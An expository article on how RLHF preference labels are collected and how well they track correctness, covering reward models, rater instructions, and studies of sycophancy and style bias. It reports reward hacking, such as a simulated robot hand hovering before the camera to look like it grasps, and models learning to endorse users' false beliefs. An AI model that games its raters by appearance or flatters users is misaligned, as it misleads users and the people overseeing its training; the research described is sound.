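# Rater guidelines and tools meant to make preference labels track correctness

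## How preference labels are collected and used in training

A preference label is a recorded judgment that one response to a prompt is better than another. Companies that build chatbots collect large numbers of these labels and train their models on them, so that the models learn to produce the kind of response that wins such comparisons. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A person who gives the labels is a rater (papers also say labeler, annotator or contractor), and a language model that does the same job is an AI rater.

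Raters often cannot check whether what they read is correct. A rater who knows no pharmacology and compares two explanations of a drug interaction will tend to pick the one that looks right, which may just be the more fluent one or the one with references. Developers have tried to correct for this with written guidelines and with tools such as web search. To judge how well either works, one has to know how the labels are used in training.

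### Before the labels

A language model is first trained to predict text, and at that stage it is poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered "George W. Bush" and then went on to executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training that included RLHF, answered in two sentences and stopped.

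Lambert divides this further training into three parts. Instruction tuning teaches the model the question-and-answer format by having it imitate good answers. Preference training, which includes RLHF, largely affects style and qualities that are hard to quantify. The newest part, where most of the recent innovation has been, rewards the model when its result passes an automatic check, such as checking the answer to a math problem. That leaves preference labels for responses that no program can easily verify, many of which are also hard for raters to verify.

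The standard recipe for preference training comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, a line of models that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts, and tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked model responses to 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. Finally, they trained the policy, the model that writes the responses, to get high scores from the reward model.

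### Ranking the responses

For each prompt, the researchers sampled between four and nine responses, mostly from the models of the first step. Raters then worked through a web page in two stages. In the first, they read the responses one at a time beside the user's instruction, scored each for overall quality from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), and filled in eleven yes/no flags. These included whether the response failed to follow the instruction, was inappropriate for a customer assistant, contained violent content, or gave harmful advice. Another flag was for "hallucination", by which Ouyang and colleagues meant made-up information on tasks such as summarization, where the response should have used only the text in the prompt.

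After that, raters saw all the responses together and ranked them from best to worst. The researchers encouraged ties where two responses seemed about equally good.

The researchers trained the reward model on the rankings alone and used the scores and flags to evaluate the models. Flagging an invented fact therefore affected training only if the rater also ranked the response lower. Raters had little prescribed help in spotting invented facts. The researchers generally told them to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, and some raters used a translation service for simple prompts in languages they did not speak.

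A ranking is split into pairs. Four responses give six pairs and nine give 36, minus any ties, which Ouyang and colleagues dropped. This is a cheap way to get labels, but the 36 pairs are far from being 36 independent judgments. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they had to process all the pairs from one prompt together. Errors are also repeated across pairs. If a rater ranks a well-written but false response first out of nine, that one misjudgment enters the data as eight wins.

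Each comparison usually went to only one contractor to save money, so there was rarely a second rater to catch a labeling error. When the researchers compared raters, the raters agreed 72.6% of the time. That rate measures consistency, so two raters who are fooled by the same fluently written mistake still count as agreeing.

### From rankings to scores

Why rank at all, if a 1–7 score is already there? Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human comparisons, found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. The difficulty is that training needs a number for each response, and a comparison is not a number. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, bridges the gap. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

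P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

where exp is the exponential function. Take a = 2 and b = 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, and the chance that a rater prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, since only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings likewise yields the chance that one beats the other.

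Fitting the reward model reverses this calculation, using known labels to find unknown scores. For each pair, the training procedure computes the probability of the rater's choice under the current scores and takes its negative logarithm as a penalty. In the example, a label in favor of A gives a penalty of 0.31, and a label in favor of B gives 1.31. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty, so the labels that the model failed to predict affect the adjustment most.

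The formula has no term for truth. Suppose raters compare many pairs of responses, each with one that is smooth but false and one that is plain but true, and they choose the false one 73% of the time. The scores that best fit those labels put the false responses about one point above the true ones.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for some human error by assuming a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random, which keeps the predicted chance of any choice at or below 95%. This is a reasonable way to treat lapses of attention, which are equally likely to favor either option. It doesn't correct for a shared tendency to trust confident prose, because those errors all favor the more confidently written option. In the data, this tendency looks the same as a real preference for confident prose, so the reward model learns it as one.

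### Training the policy

In the last step, which used no human labels, the reward model scored responses in place of human raters. The InstructGPT policy generated responses to some 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The run comprised 256,000 episodes, each with one scored response, or roughly eight per prompt.

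The researchers subtracted a penalty from each score for drifting away from the model produced in the first step. The penalty was 0.02 times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the first-step model, so a response whose log-probability had risen by 50 lost one point of reward. The penalty is meant to keep the policy from exploiting quirks in the reward model, which was trained on a limited number of comparisons and is unreliable on text unlike them.

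Developers can also repeat the cycle by collecting new labels on the latest policy's responses. When Christiano and colleagues gathered labels only at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The InstructGPT researchers could also repeat the cycle, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

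Direct preference optimization trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Lambert describes it as a simpler way to solve the same optimization problem. Label quality matters about as much with this method, because a wrong label still pushes the policy toward the wrong response.

This training has a large effect on a model. Raters preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Some of the gain was in correctness. On tasks where the response should have used only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters could check these responses against the text on the screen. The comparison overstates the labels' effect, because InstructGPT was also trained on answers the contractors wrote themselves.

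### The robot hand

The problem of raters judging by appearance arose before anyone applied the method to chatbots. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but ended up placing its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. Raters in this project watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one. In the paper's experiments, each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer.

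The clips were flat images, so a hand in front of an object could look much like a hand around it. If raters favor such clips, the reward model scores them highly, and training moves the policy toward that behavior. Hovering in the right place is presumably also easier than grasping. This can happen without any intention to deceive. DeepMind (2020) retold the case and named human feedback as one possible source of error in a reward model. OpenAI wrote in its own post that the method can do no better than the rater's sense of what "look[s] correct", and that a rater with a poor grasp of the task may give less useful feedback.

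The researchers added thick white lines to the display to make depth easier to estimate. The same raters could then tell a grasping hand from a hovering one in the same few seconds, and the algorithm did not need to change. OpenAI reported that this dealt with the problem, but gave no figures. It called the lines a fix for "this particular problem", which seems appropriately modest. The lines helped because someone had already worked out that raters were missing depth. It is much less obvious what to add to the display when the response is a paragraph about case law.

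Better instructions probably would not have stopped raters from mistaking the hovering hand for a grasping one. For its other robot tasks, the team gave contractors a written guide that included the rule "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." This is sound advice against guessing, but the hand appeared to be grasping in the clip, so a rater could have followed the rule and still made the mistake.

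Developers have two kinds of remedy for such labels, instructions and aids. Instructions tell raters what to look for and how much weight to give it. For example, the guide for the Atari games told contractors to play each game themselves for five minutes first, and to click "can't tell" when a clip truly confused them, which kept the pair out of the data. Instructions can also affect the finished model in unplanned ways. InstructGPT tended to hedge. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility and the reward model had picked this up.

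Aids change what a rater can find out. One example is the white lines added to video of a simulated robot to help raters judge depth. For chatbots, the main aids are quoted sources, web search, running the code in a response, and critiques, which are lists of alleged faults written by a model. An aid that exposes an error is of limited use if the instructions tell raters to give something else more weight. InstructGPT's raters, for example, were told to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness when labeling training data.

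## What it means for a label to track correctness

Instructions and aids are both meant to get raters to choose the correct response because it is correct. The reason matters as much as the choice, because a rater who picks a true answer for its neat layout would also have picked a false answer with that layout. The resulting label is the same as one from a rater who looked the answer up.

### Appearance and outcome

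A judgment of appearance is a label that depends only on features visible on reading the response, such as fluency, confidence, length or citations. A judgment of outcome is a label that depends on whether the response is true or works, which the rater has checked in a way that could have given the opposite answer. We can tell which one a rater has made by imagining a change to the response's correctness that leaves its surface alone, such as moving a date ten years. A judgment of outcome should then change at least some of the time, while a judgment of appearance will stay the same.

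A response might prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even by writing them as 2m + 1 and 2n + 1 and showing that their sum, 2m + 2n + 2, is twice m + n + 1. A rater who knows some algebra can follow this without opening a book or running a program. Everything that decides the label is on the page, but the label is still a judgment of outcome, because the rater checks each step and would not have approved the proof if one were wrong. If a rater who can't read algebra approves the same proof, the approval rests on the symbols and the confident tone. Whether a label is a judgment of outcome therefore depends on what the rater did, which can't be determined from the response alone.

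Suppose a response claims that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy and cites a journal article. The rater sees the reference, doesn't open it, and prefers this response to one without a reference. The rater is judging appearance, since the label would be the same if the article reported the opposite or didn't exist. A rater who always favors references will still beat chance if responses with references are true more often than responses without them, but has no way to notice when that stops being so. By opening the article, the rater could check for support, meaning that the cited passage backs the claim. The claim could still be false, because the passage may itself be wrong.

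When a rater runs a program once, the label rests on an outcome for that input and on extrapolation for all others, perhaps from how competent the code looks. Suppose the task is to sort a list, and the rater enters 3, 1, 2 and gets back 1, 2, 3. This run would have exposed a crash or a wrong order, but not a program that silently drops repeated numbers. If the program has that bug, the rater has accepted an incorrect response, which is a false positive. A program that fails on 10% of inputs will pass one randomly chosen test 90% of the time and ten such tests 35% of the time. Judging by outcome is therefore a matter of degree, which depends on how many of the possible errors the check would have exposed.

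Style is a fair tiebreaker when two responses are equally sound, but it becomes a problem when one of them is wrong. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants compared a human's annotations of ableist language with an AI model's. They agreed with the two about equally often sentence by sentence, but 43.9% of respondents preferred the AI's work overall and 23.4% preferred the human's. The paper attributes this gap to style and structure.

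### Agreement among raters

Developers often report their raters' agreement rate, partly because they can compute it without knowing the right answers. But agreement shows only that raters are consistent. Five raters who share the false belief that fingernails keep growing after death will agree perfectly on that question and all be wrong. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, calls this consistency reliability and distinguishes it from validity, which means measuring the correct thing.

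Disagreement between raters limits how accurate their labels can be. When two raters choose differently and only one response is correct, one of them must be wrong. InstructGPT's raters agreed 72.6% of the time. If every pair had contained exactly one correct response (many surely did not), the remaining 27.4% would have limited their average accuracy to 86.3%. With the same agreement rate, their average accuracy could have been as low as 13.7% if every agreement had been a shared mistake.

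AI raters can agree with each other and still rank answers in the wrong order. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.51 between GPT-4 and Claude-1, and 0.08 between crowd-workers and experts. Yet both AI raters scored answers with about three minor factual errors above correct answers half as long. Choosing the pair of raters with the highest agreement in that experiment would therefore have meant choosing two that favored longer answers.

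### Random and systematic errors

Some wrong labels are close to random, because the rater misread a line, clicked the wrong button, or was never sure. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember about a person, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. One would expect this rate if each participant had a fixed preference and recorded the opposite one time in five. These comparisons were matters of taste, and people may well be more consistent about facts.

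Adding raters can correct random errors. If each rater independently picks the correct response 80% of the time, the majority of five raters picks it 94% of the time. But adding raters can make the labels worse when errors consistently favor a style. Suppose the incorrect response is more polished, and each rater picks it 60% of the time. A single rater is then right 40% of the time, while the majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

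When a developer buys one label per pair and relies on the reward model to average across pairs, random errors narrow the score gap between correct and incorrect responses but leave the correct ones ahead. If labels favor polished falsehoods over correct responses 60% of the time, the falsehoods score 0.41 points higher under the Bradley-Terry formula, and collecting more labels with the same bias would only make that estimate more precise.

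Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens next for one systematic error. Sycophancy, in their usage, is a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. Suppose a share p of the model's responses to such users agree with them and the rest correct them. If the reward model scores the agreeing responses higher by an average of Δ, light training changes the share by approximately

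β × p × (1 − p) × Δ

where β is the strength of the training. With p = 0.3, β = 0.5 and the gap of 0.41 from the example above, agreement with false beliefs rises by about four percentage points. If the reward model favors corrections, Δ is negative and the share falls. Nothing happens when p is 0 or 1, because training of this kind can only reweight responses that the model already produces.

Shapira and colleagues contrast learned rewards with rewards from unit tests or a proof checker. When a reward of the second kind favors wrong answers, the test is badly specified and can be fixed. A learned reward that favors agreement may accurately reflect what raters chose, in which case the fault is in the labels.

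### A formula for label accuracy

A small invented model helps to separate what instructions can do from what aids can do. Consider only pairs with one correct and one incorrect response. Label accuracy, A, is the share of these pairs in which the label favors the correct response. It depends on three numbers:

- the detection rate, d, is the chance that the rater finds the error in the incorrect response
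- the error weight, w, is the chance that an error, once found, decides the label
- style luck, s, is the chance that the correct response wins when no error decides the label

The rater finds the error and acts on it with probability dw, and the correct response then wins. In the remaining cases appearance decides, and the correct response wins with probability s. Therefore

A = dw + (1 − dw)s

Suppose a rater finds 40% of errors (d = 0.4) and lets half of those decide the label (w = 0.5). Otherwise the rater chooses on style, which favors the correct and incorrect responses equally often. Then dw is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and A, the share of labels that favor the correct response, is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. An instruction to put correctness above everything else might raise w to 1, while a search tool might instead raise d to 0.8. The table gives the results, along with a case in which the incorrect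 response is usually better written.

| | d | w | A when s = 0.5 | A when s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or aid | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Instruction only | 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Aid only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.8 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Because d and w multiply, each remedy adds more when the other is in place. With s at 0.5, either remedy alone adds 0.10, and the two together add 0.30. Finding some errors doesn't guarantee labels better than a coin toss. In the right-hand column, with s at 0.3 and no help, the rater catches and penalizes a fifth of the errors but still favors the wrong response more often than not.

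Accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether labels track correctness. A rater who never finds an error, with s at 0.6, also has an accuracy of 0.60. That rater judges only by appearance, and the labels are more often right than wrong only because correct responses tend to look better. If incorrect responses came to look better, the labels would be more often wrong. The part of A that tracks correctness is dw.

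It's possible to raise both d and w at once if someone already has the answers. In a human audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators saw the reference answer beside two anonymous responses, which should bring d close to 1 for a question with a definite answer. The instructions should also bring w close to 1, because they made correctness the primary consideration and allowed length, fluency, politeness and formatting to count only when the responses were tied on correctness and on how they handled signals in the prompt. Annotators could also call a tie or say they couldn't judge. But a developer with a reference answer for every prompt could often have a program compare the responses with it, and the hard cases for preference labels are the prompts without one.

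The formula makes two assumptions that don't hold in real labeling. It assumes one error per pair, but a long response may contain several, and a rater needs to find only one of them. If a rater has a 20% chance of spotting each of three errors, the chance of spotting at least one is 49%. The formula also assumes that raters never mistake something correct for an error. A rater who does so in the correct response will sometimes vote against it, so true accuracy would be lower than the formula predicts.

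The assumption most likely to fail is that d and w don't depend on style. Good writing can hide an error as well as compensate for it, and raters seem to notice fewer factual errors in assertive text. Suppose the incorrect response is the polished one in half the pairs, with d at 0.2 and s at 0.3, and the plain one in the other half, with d at 0.6 and s at 0.7. With w at 1, accuracy is 0.44 in the first half and 0.88 in the second, or 0.66 overall. Putting the averages of d and s into the formula gives 0.70, which is too high. The values of d and s can also change, because training on the labels changes the responses that raters see next.

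### Sycophantic answers

The best-known measurements of unaided labels come from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that brown sugar is healthier than white. For each one, a language model wrote a response that agreed with the mistaken user and another that corrected the user and explained why. To make the agreeing responses persuasive, the researchers told the model to deceive subtly, generated 4,096 attempts at each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

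Five crowd-workers judged each pair, for a total of 1,330 comparisons. They saw the prompt and the two responses, said which was better, and were told not to look anything up. They tended to prefer the truthful response, even though the other had been selected to fool them. This preference became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The crowd-workers had an advantage over real users, because they were not the person whose belief was under discussion.

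Sharma and colleagues used a rough scale for the difficulty of misconceptions. They ranked each one by the probability of it being true that Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time, assigned, which was below 1% for 76% of them. They also conceded that a few of the supposed misconceptions might be correct.

The reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from human labels, rated the sycophantic response above a one-sentence correction 95% of the time. The correction said only that the user seemed to be wrong, which a rater might fairly call unhelpful, so some of this result is a preference for explanation. When the correction included a full explanation, the reward model usually rated it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still rated the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time.

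Sharma and colleagues also looked for the same tendency in ordinary training data. They sampled 15,000 pairs from hh-rlhf, a public set of Anthropic's preference labels, and had GPT-4 compare the responses on 23 features, such as politeness, truthfulness and whether the response matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the human label for 71.3% of unseen pairs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also raised a response's chance of being preferred, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6%.

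That analysis did not separate responses that agree with a user who is right from responses that agree with a user who is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) did, using an automated grader that judged how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. For each dataset, it calculates how often the preferred response agreed with the user more than the other response did, minus how often it agreed less. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in hh-rlhf, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on chatbot responses, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. In all three, the two responses most often agreed with the user to the same degree.

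Much of the gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, it was 14.5 points in hh-rlhf and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena, and a label that favors agreement with such claims tracks correctness. The datasets differed on invalid claims about moral and interpersonal matters, where the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in hh-rlhf and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred pushback. The validity judgments depend on the grader, and validity is hard to define for moral claims. Still, the results weaken the idea that raters generally reward flattery. The direction of the error seems to depend on who the raters are and what the developer has asked them to do, so a developer can change it.

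Labels are also unlikely to be the only source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found some of it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families. Models that had only learned to predict text largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every model with further training showed this behavior. The further training included imitating written answers as well as preference training, so the result doesn't show whether the labels caused it.

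### Factual errors and bad grammar

Wu and Aji tested the effect of appearance more directly, using answers with deliberate flaws. For each of 40 general questions that need no special expertise, they had GPT-4 write 12 types of answer, which differed in the severity of any factual errors, the presence of spelling or grammatical mistakes, and length (about 50 or 100 words). They edited answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. They compared every type with every other on each question, in both orders, making 5,280 comparisons.

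The 377 crowd-workers saw the question and two answers, then waited at least 20 seconds before choosing an answer or declaring a tie. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 comparisons under the same instructions. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

| Answer type | Crowd-workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
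|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Grammatical errors, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Crowd-workers rated answers with several major errors 55 points above correct answers half as long, a lead that corresponds to winning about 58% of the time. They rated answers with major errors only 10 points above answers with bad grammar, a negligible difference. The errors were obvious. For example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing.

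Wu and Aji concluded that crowd-workers don't check facts, but the ratings could also mean that many of them weren't reading closely. All the crowd ratings lie between 921 and 1091, so these raters barely distinguished between types of answer. Long correct answers led long answers with major errors by 66 points, which implies that a crowd-worker would favor the correct one about 59% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. An expert would favor it about 83% of the time.

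The experts ranked the answers differently from the crowd. They rated answers with major errors well below both short answers and answers with bad grammar. They were less strict about minor errors, and rated long answers with several of them (1024) almost the same as short correct answers (1029). GPT-4 and Claude-1 rated answers with major errors below short correct answers but above answers with bad grammar, so they penalized bad grammar more than false statements.

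### Newer measurements

A more recent experiment comes close to measuring dw on its own. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had one model write two responses to each of 100 factual prompts. They then planted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one response of each pair and tried to leave its style unchanged. Three non-expert annotators declared a tie 18% of the time. When they chose a response, they picked the one without the planted errors 76.83% of the time.

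Since the two responses looked alike, s should be about 0.5, which reduces the formula to dw = 2A − 1. So dw is 0.54, or 0.44 if each tie counts as half a correct choice. This suggests the annotators found and acted on the planted errors roughly half the time. The estimate is rough because the other response may have contained mistakes that nobody planted.

Current work on style mostly studies models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how often reward models and people preferred responses that had been altered to add a particular feature. Their preference rates differed by more than 50% for vagueness and for jargon, both of which the reward models preferred more often, but by only about 15% for structured formatting. A reward model's bias can therefore be considerably larger than its raters' bias. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) found that rewriting a scientific idea in a different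 style, without changing its content, biased AI raters' evaluations.

Findeis and colleagues also found labels worse than chance when they paired correct solutions to difficult programming problems with failed attempts by GPT-4. AI raters without tools preferred the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs. In the formula, finding an error can only help the correct response, so an accuracy of 0.26 means that s was at most 0.26. The researchers suspect that the raters, which were also OpenAI models, favored code that resembled their own.

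## Instructions that rank truthfulness against helpfulness

A rater may have to choose between a response that is accurate but curt and one that is thorough but gets a date wrong. A rater who spots the wrong date still has to decide how much it should count. Developers try to settle this in their written instructions, mostly by ranking criteria such as truthfulness and helpfulness by importance. In the formula for label accuracy, this ranking affects w, the chance that an error decides the label once the rater has found it.

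OpenAI's early work on summaries is a useful first case because raters had the original text and could check whether it supported each summary.

### Copied sentences

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Raters from Scale AI, a data-labeling company, read each text and chose the best of four summaries. Their instructions, only a few lines long, described a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. They described a bad summary as one that included information missing from the text or, for news articles, quotations that didn't match the article word for word.

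After training on 60,000 of these labels, the model mostly copied. It reproduced whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, though it had some sense of what to copy and tended to skip greetings and other preamble. The researchers had told raters to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy, but had not told them to penalize copying, and a sentence lifted from an article usually stays true to it. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind themselves, they counted these as accurate:

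| Model | Reddit posts (of 30) | News articles (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 6 | 6 |
| Trained on human-written summaries | 8 | 19 |
| Trained on preference labels | 26 | 29 |
| Trained on human-written summaries, then on preference labels | 11 | 20 |

The model in the last row had first learned from human-written summaries. It copied much less and paraphrased instead, often badly, swapping names or merging sentences that didn't belong together. Preference training then raised the number of accurate summaries by three for Reddit and one for news. The samples are small, but they suggest that the labels made the model accurate mainly by getting it to copy, and did little to correct its paraphrasing.

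Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. It may have been the easiest way to be accurate, so training reinforced it. Or some raters may have looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. A rater who uses this test will seldom accept an invented fact, but will also reject accurate summaries worded differently from the source.

The researchers didn't watch the raters at work, so they only suspect the shortcut. They suspect it partly because the raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The agreement rates are also consistent with it. For Reddit posts, two raters chose the same summary out of four 46% of the time, two researchers did so 61% of the time, and a rater and a researcher only 38%. Raters who share a habit that the researchers lack would produce this pattern, although the gap between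 46% and 38% is small given the margins of error.

### Closer training of raters

A year later, much of the same team tried to fix the mismatch between raters and researchers by supervising raters more closely, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers compared many summaries themselves before drafting the instructions, and discussed disagreements with a small group of raters. New raters then went through paid training, which sometimes showed them immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, and dismissed the raters who performed worst. They also collected labels in large batches. In the earlier project, labels had fed into model training continuously, so some of a poor rater's labels had already been used by the time anyone noticed the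 problem.

On one set of comparisons, raters now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). Across all of the reward model's training data, the researchers estimated that raters agreed with them 73% of the time. In the earlier project, raters had fallen well short of the researchers' own agreement rate. Too much changed at once to tell how much the written instructions contributed to the improvement.

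Agreement with researchers also shows only that raters have learned the researchers' priorities, which did not put accuracy first. The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Qualities higher on the list generally counted for more, but the researchers told raters there were no fixed rules for trading them off.

In one of the paper's examples, a woman writes that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14 and she may break down in front of her future mother-in-law. She also describes trouble with her bridal party. One summary covers both topics but says she is unsure whether to try on dresses, which she never says. The other is accurate but leaves out most of the post, mentioning only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four of seven raters chose the inaccurate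 summary. They may well have noticed the error and still followed their instructions correctly, because the instructions ranked essence above accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues picked this pair to illustrate a conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

The same project weakens one reason for suspecting that the earlier raters had used a shortcut. Its raters also preferred a crude alternative, the first three sentences of a news article, to the human-written summary. Stiennon and colleagues examined the 20 comparisons, out of 143, in which this preference was strongest. The human-written summary left out a key point in 13 of them and contained information that wasn't in the article in 10, probably because these "summaries" were highlights from news sites, written for people who had already seen the headline. The raters were penalizing real faults,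 so preferring copied sentences to a human-written summary is not in itself a sign of careless rating, at least for news.

### InstructGPT's two orders of priority

Raters for InstructGPT had a wider range of prompts and judged whether each response was helpful, truthful and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about".

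The instructions printed in the InstructGPT paper were used only in the final evaluations, where raters judged the finished models. The reward model that shaped InstructGPT's behavior learned from labels by raters who put helpfulness first.

The researchers' reasons for this choice mostly concern refusals. A model that puts harmlessness first has to refuse some requests, but how many it should refuse depends on the application, and it might learn to refuse innocent ones too. This worry is sensible for harmlessness but applies less to truthfulness, since a model can usually stop inventing dates without refusing anything. The researchers nevertheless changed the ranking of both criteria together, and said they were looking into ways to sometimes put both first in training.

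The evaluation instructions define a truthful response as one that "contains accurate information, and doesn't mislead the user". The examples cover three kinds of failure. On a task such as summarization, the response should not add details that the input doesn't support. Responses should also not make clearly false claims about the world, such as conspiracy theories, or mislead the user without stating a falsehood. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for instance, the response should reject the premise instead of saying that the reason is unclear.

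In most cases, raters had to place the more truthful and harmless response above the more helpful one. There was one exception. The more helpful response should win if all of these conditions held:

- it was much more helpful than the other response
- it was only slightly less truthful or harmless
- the task did not seem to be in a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice

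Another rule covered pairs of responses that were similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways. The rater judged which was more likely to harm the person who would use it and ranked that one lower. If the task didn't make this clear, the rater marked a tie.

For borderline cases, raters asked themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help. This question may again lead them to favor responses that only look correct, since a customer, like a rater, may be unable to check them.

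### A wine stain and a drug dose

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Response A explains the process step by step, warns against putting the shirt in the dryer too early, and says what to do if the stain has dried. It also wrongly claims that salt bleaches the wine, when salt only soaks it up. Response B says to blot the stain and wash the shirt, which is correct but not very helpful. Response A is much more helpful, its mistake doesn't affect the shirt, and the stakes are low. This meets all the conditions for the exception, so A should win even if the rater knows the claim about salt is false.

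Suppose the user asks how much acetaminophen an adult can take for a headache. Response A explains how long to wait between doses, which cold remedies contain the same drug, and the signs of an overdose, but gives the daily maximum as 5 grams instead of the usual 4. Response B gives the correct limit and tells the user to follow the label. Even if the wrong digit makes A only slightly less truthful, the exception doesn't apply because medical advice is a high-stakes domain, so the rater should prefer B.

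The table shows which response wins under each order. The last two columns separate raters who find the error from raters who miss it.

| Question | Helpfulness first | Truthfulness first, error found | Truthfulness first, error missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine stain | A | A | A |
| Drug dose | Probably A | B | A |

Changing the order changes only one result, and only for a rater who already knows the limit or looks it up. A rater who doesn't know it sees two responses that both seem accurate and chooses A because it is much fuller. That rater prefers the dangerous response even while following the truth-first instructions perfectly.

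The first column includes the word "probably" because raters may not treat truthfulness and helpfulness as separate. A rater who knows that the dose is wrong could reasonably call response A unhelpful, since taking too much of a drug helps nobody. To the extent that raters think this way, a helpfulness-first order reduces accuracy less than you would expect from its wording. It reduces accuracy most when a response contains an error but the rater still finds it useful, such as an otherwise good biography with an invented detail.

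The exception also caps w. If it covers 30% of the errors that raters find, w can't exceed 0.7, however carefully raters follow the instructions. With a detection rate of 0.4 and s at 0.5, label accuracy is then 0.64, compared with 0.70 if every known error decided the label. This loss of accuracy may be acceptable, because the person with the stained shirt is better off with response A, and preference labels are supposed to reflect that too. But if a developer used the same rule for training labels, the reward model would have to learn from examples alone that small errors are acceptable in laundry advice but not in medical advice. The human audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* avoided this problem by letting style count only as a tiebreaker.

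### What the hallucination figures show

On closed-domain tasks, where the response should use only what is in the prompt, the rate of made-up information fell from 41% for GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT. Labelers put helpfulness first when producing InstructGPT's training labels, so the improvement did not depend on putting truthfulness first, although the published instructions make it look that way.

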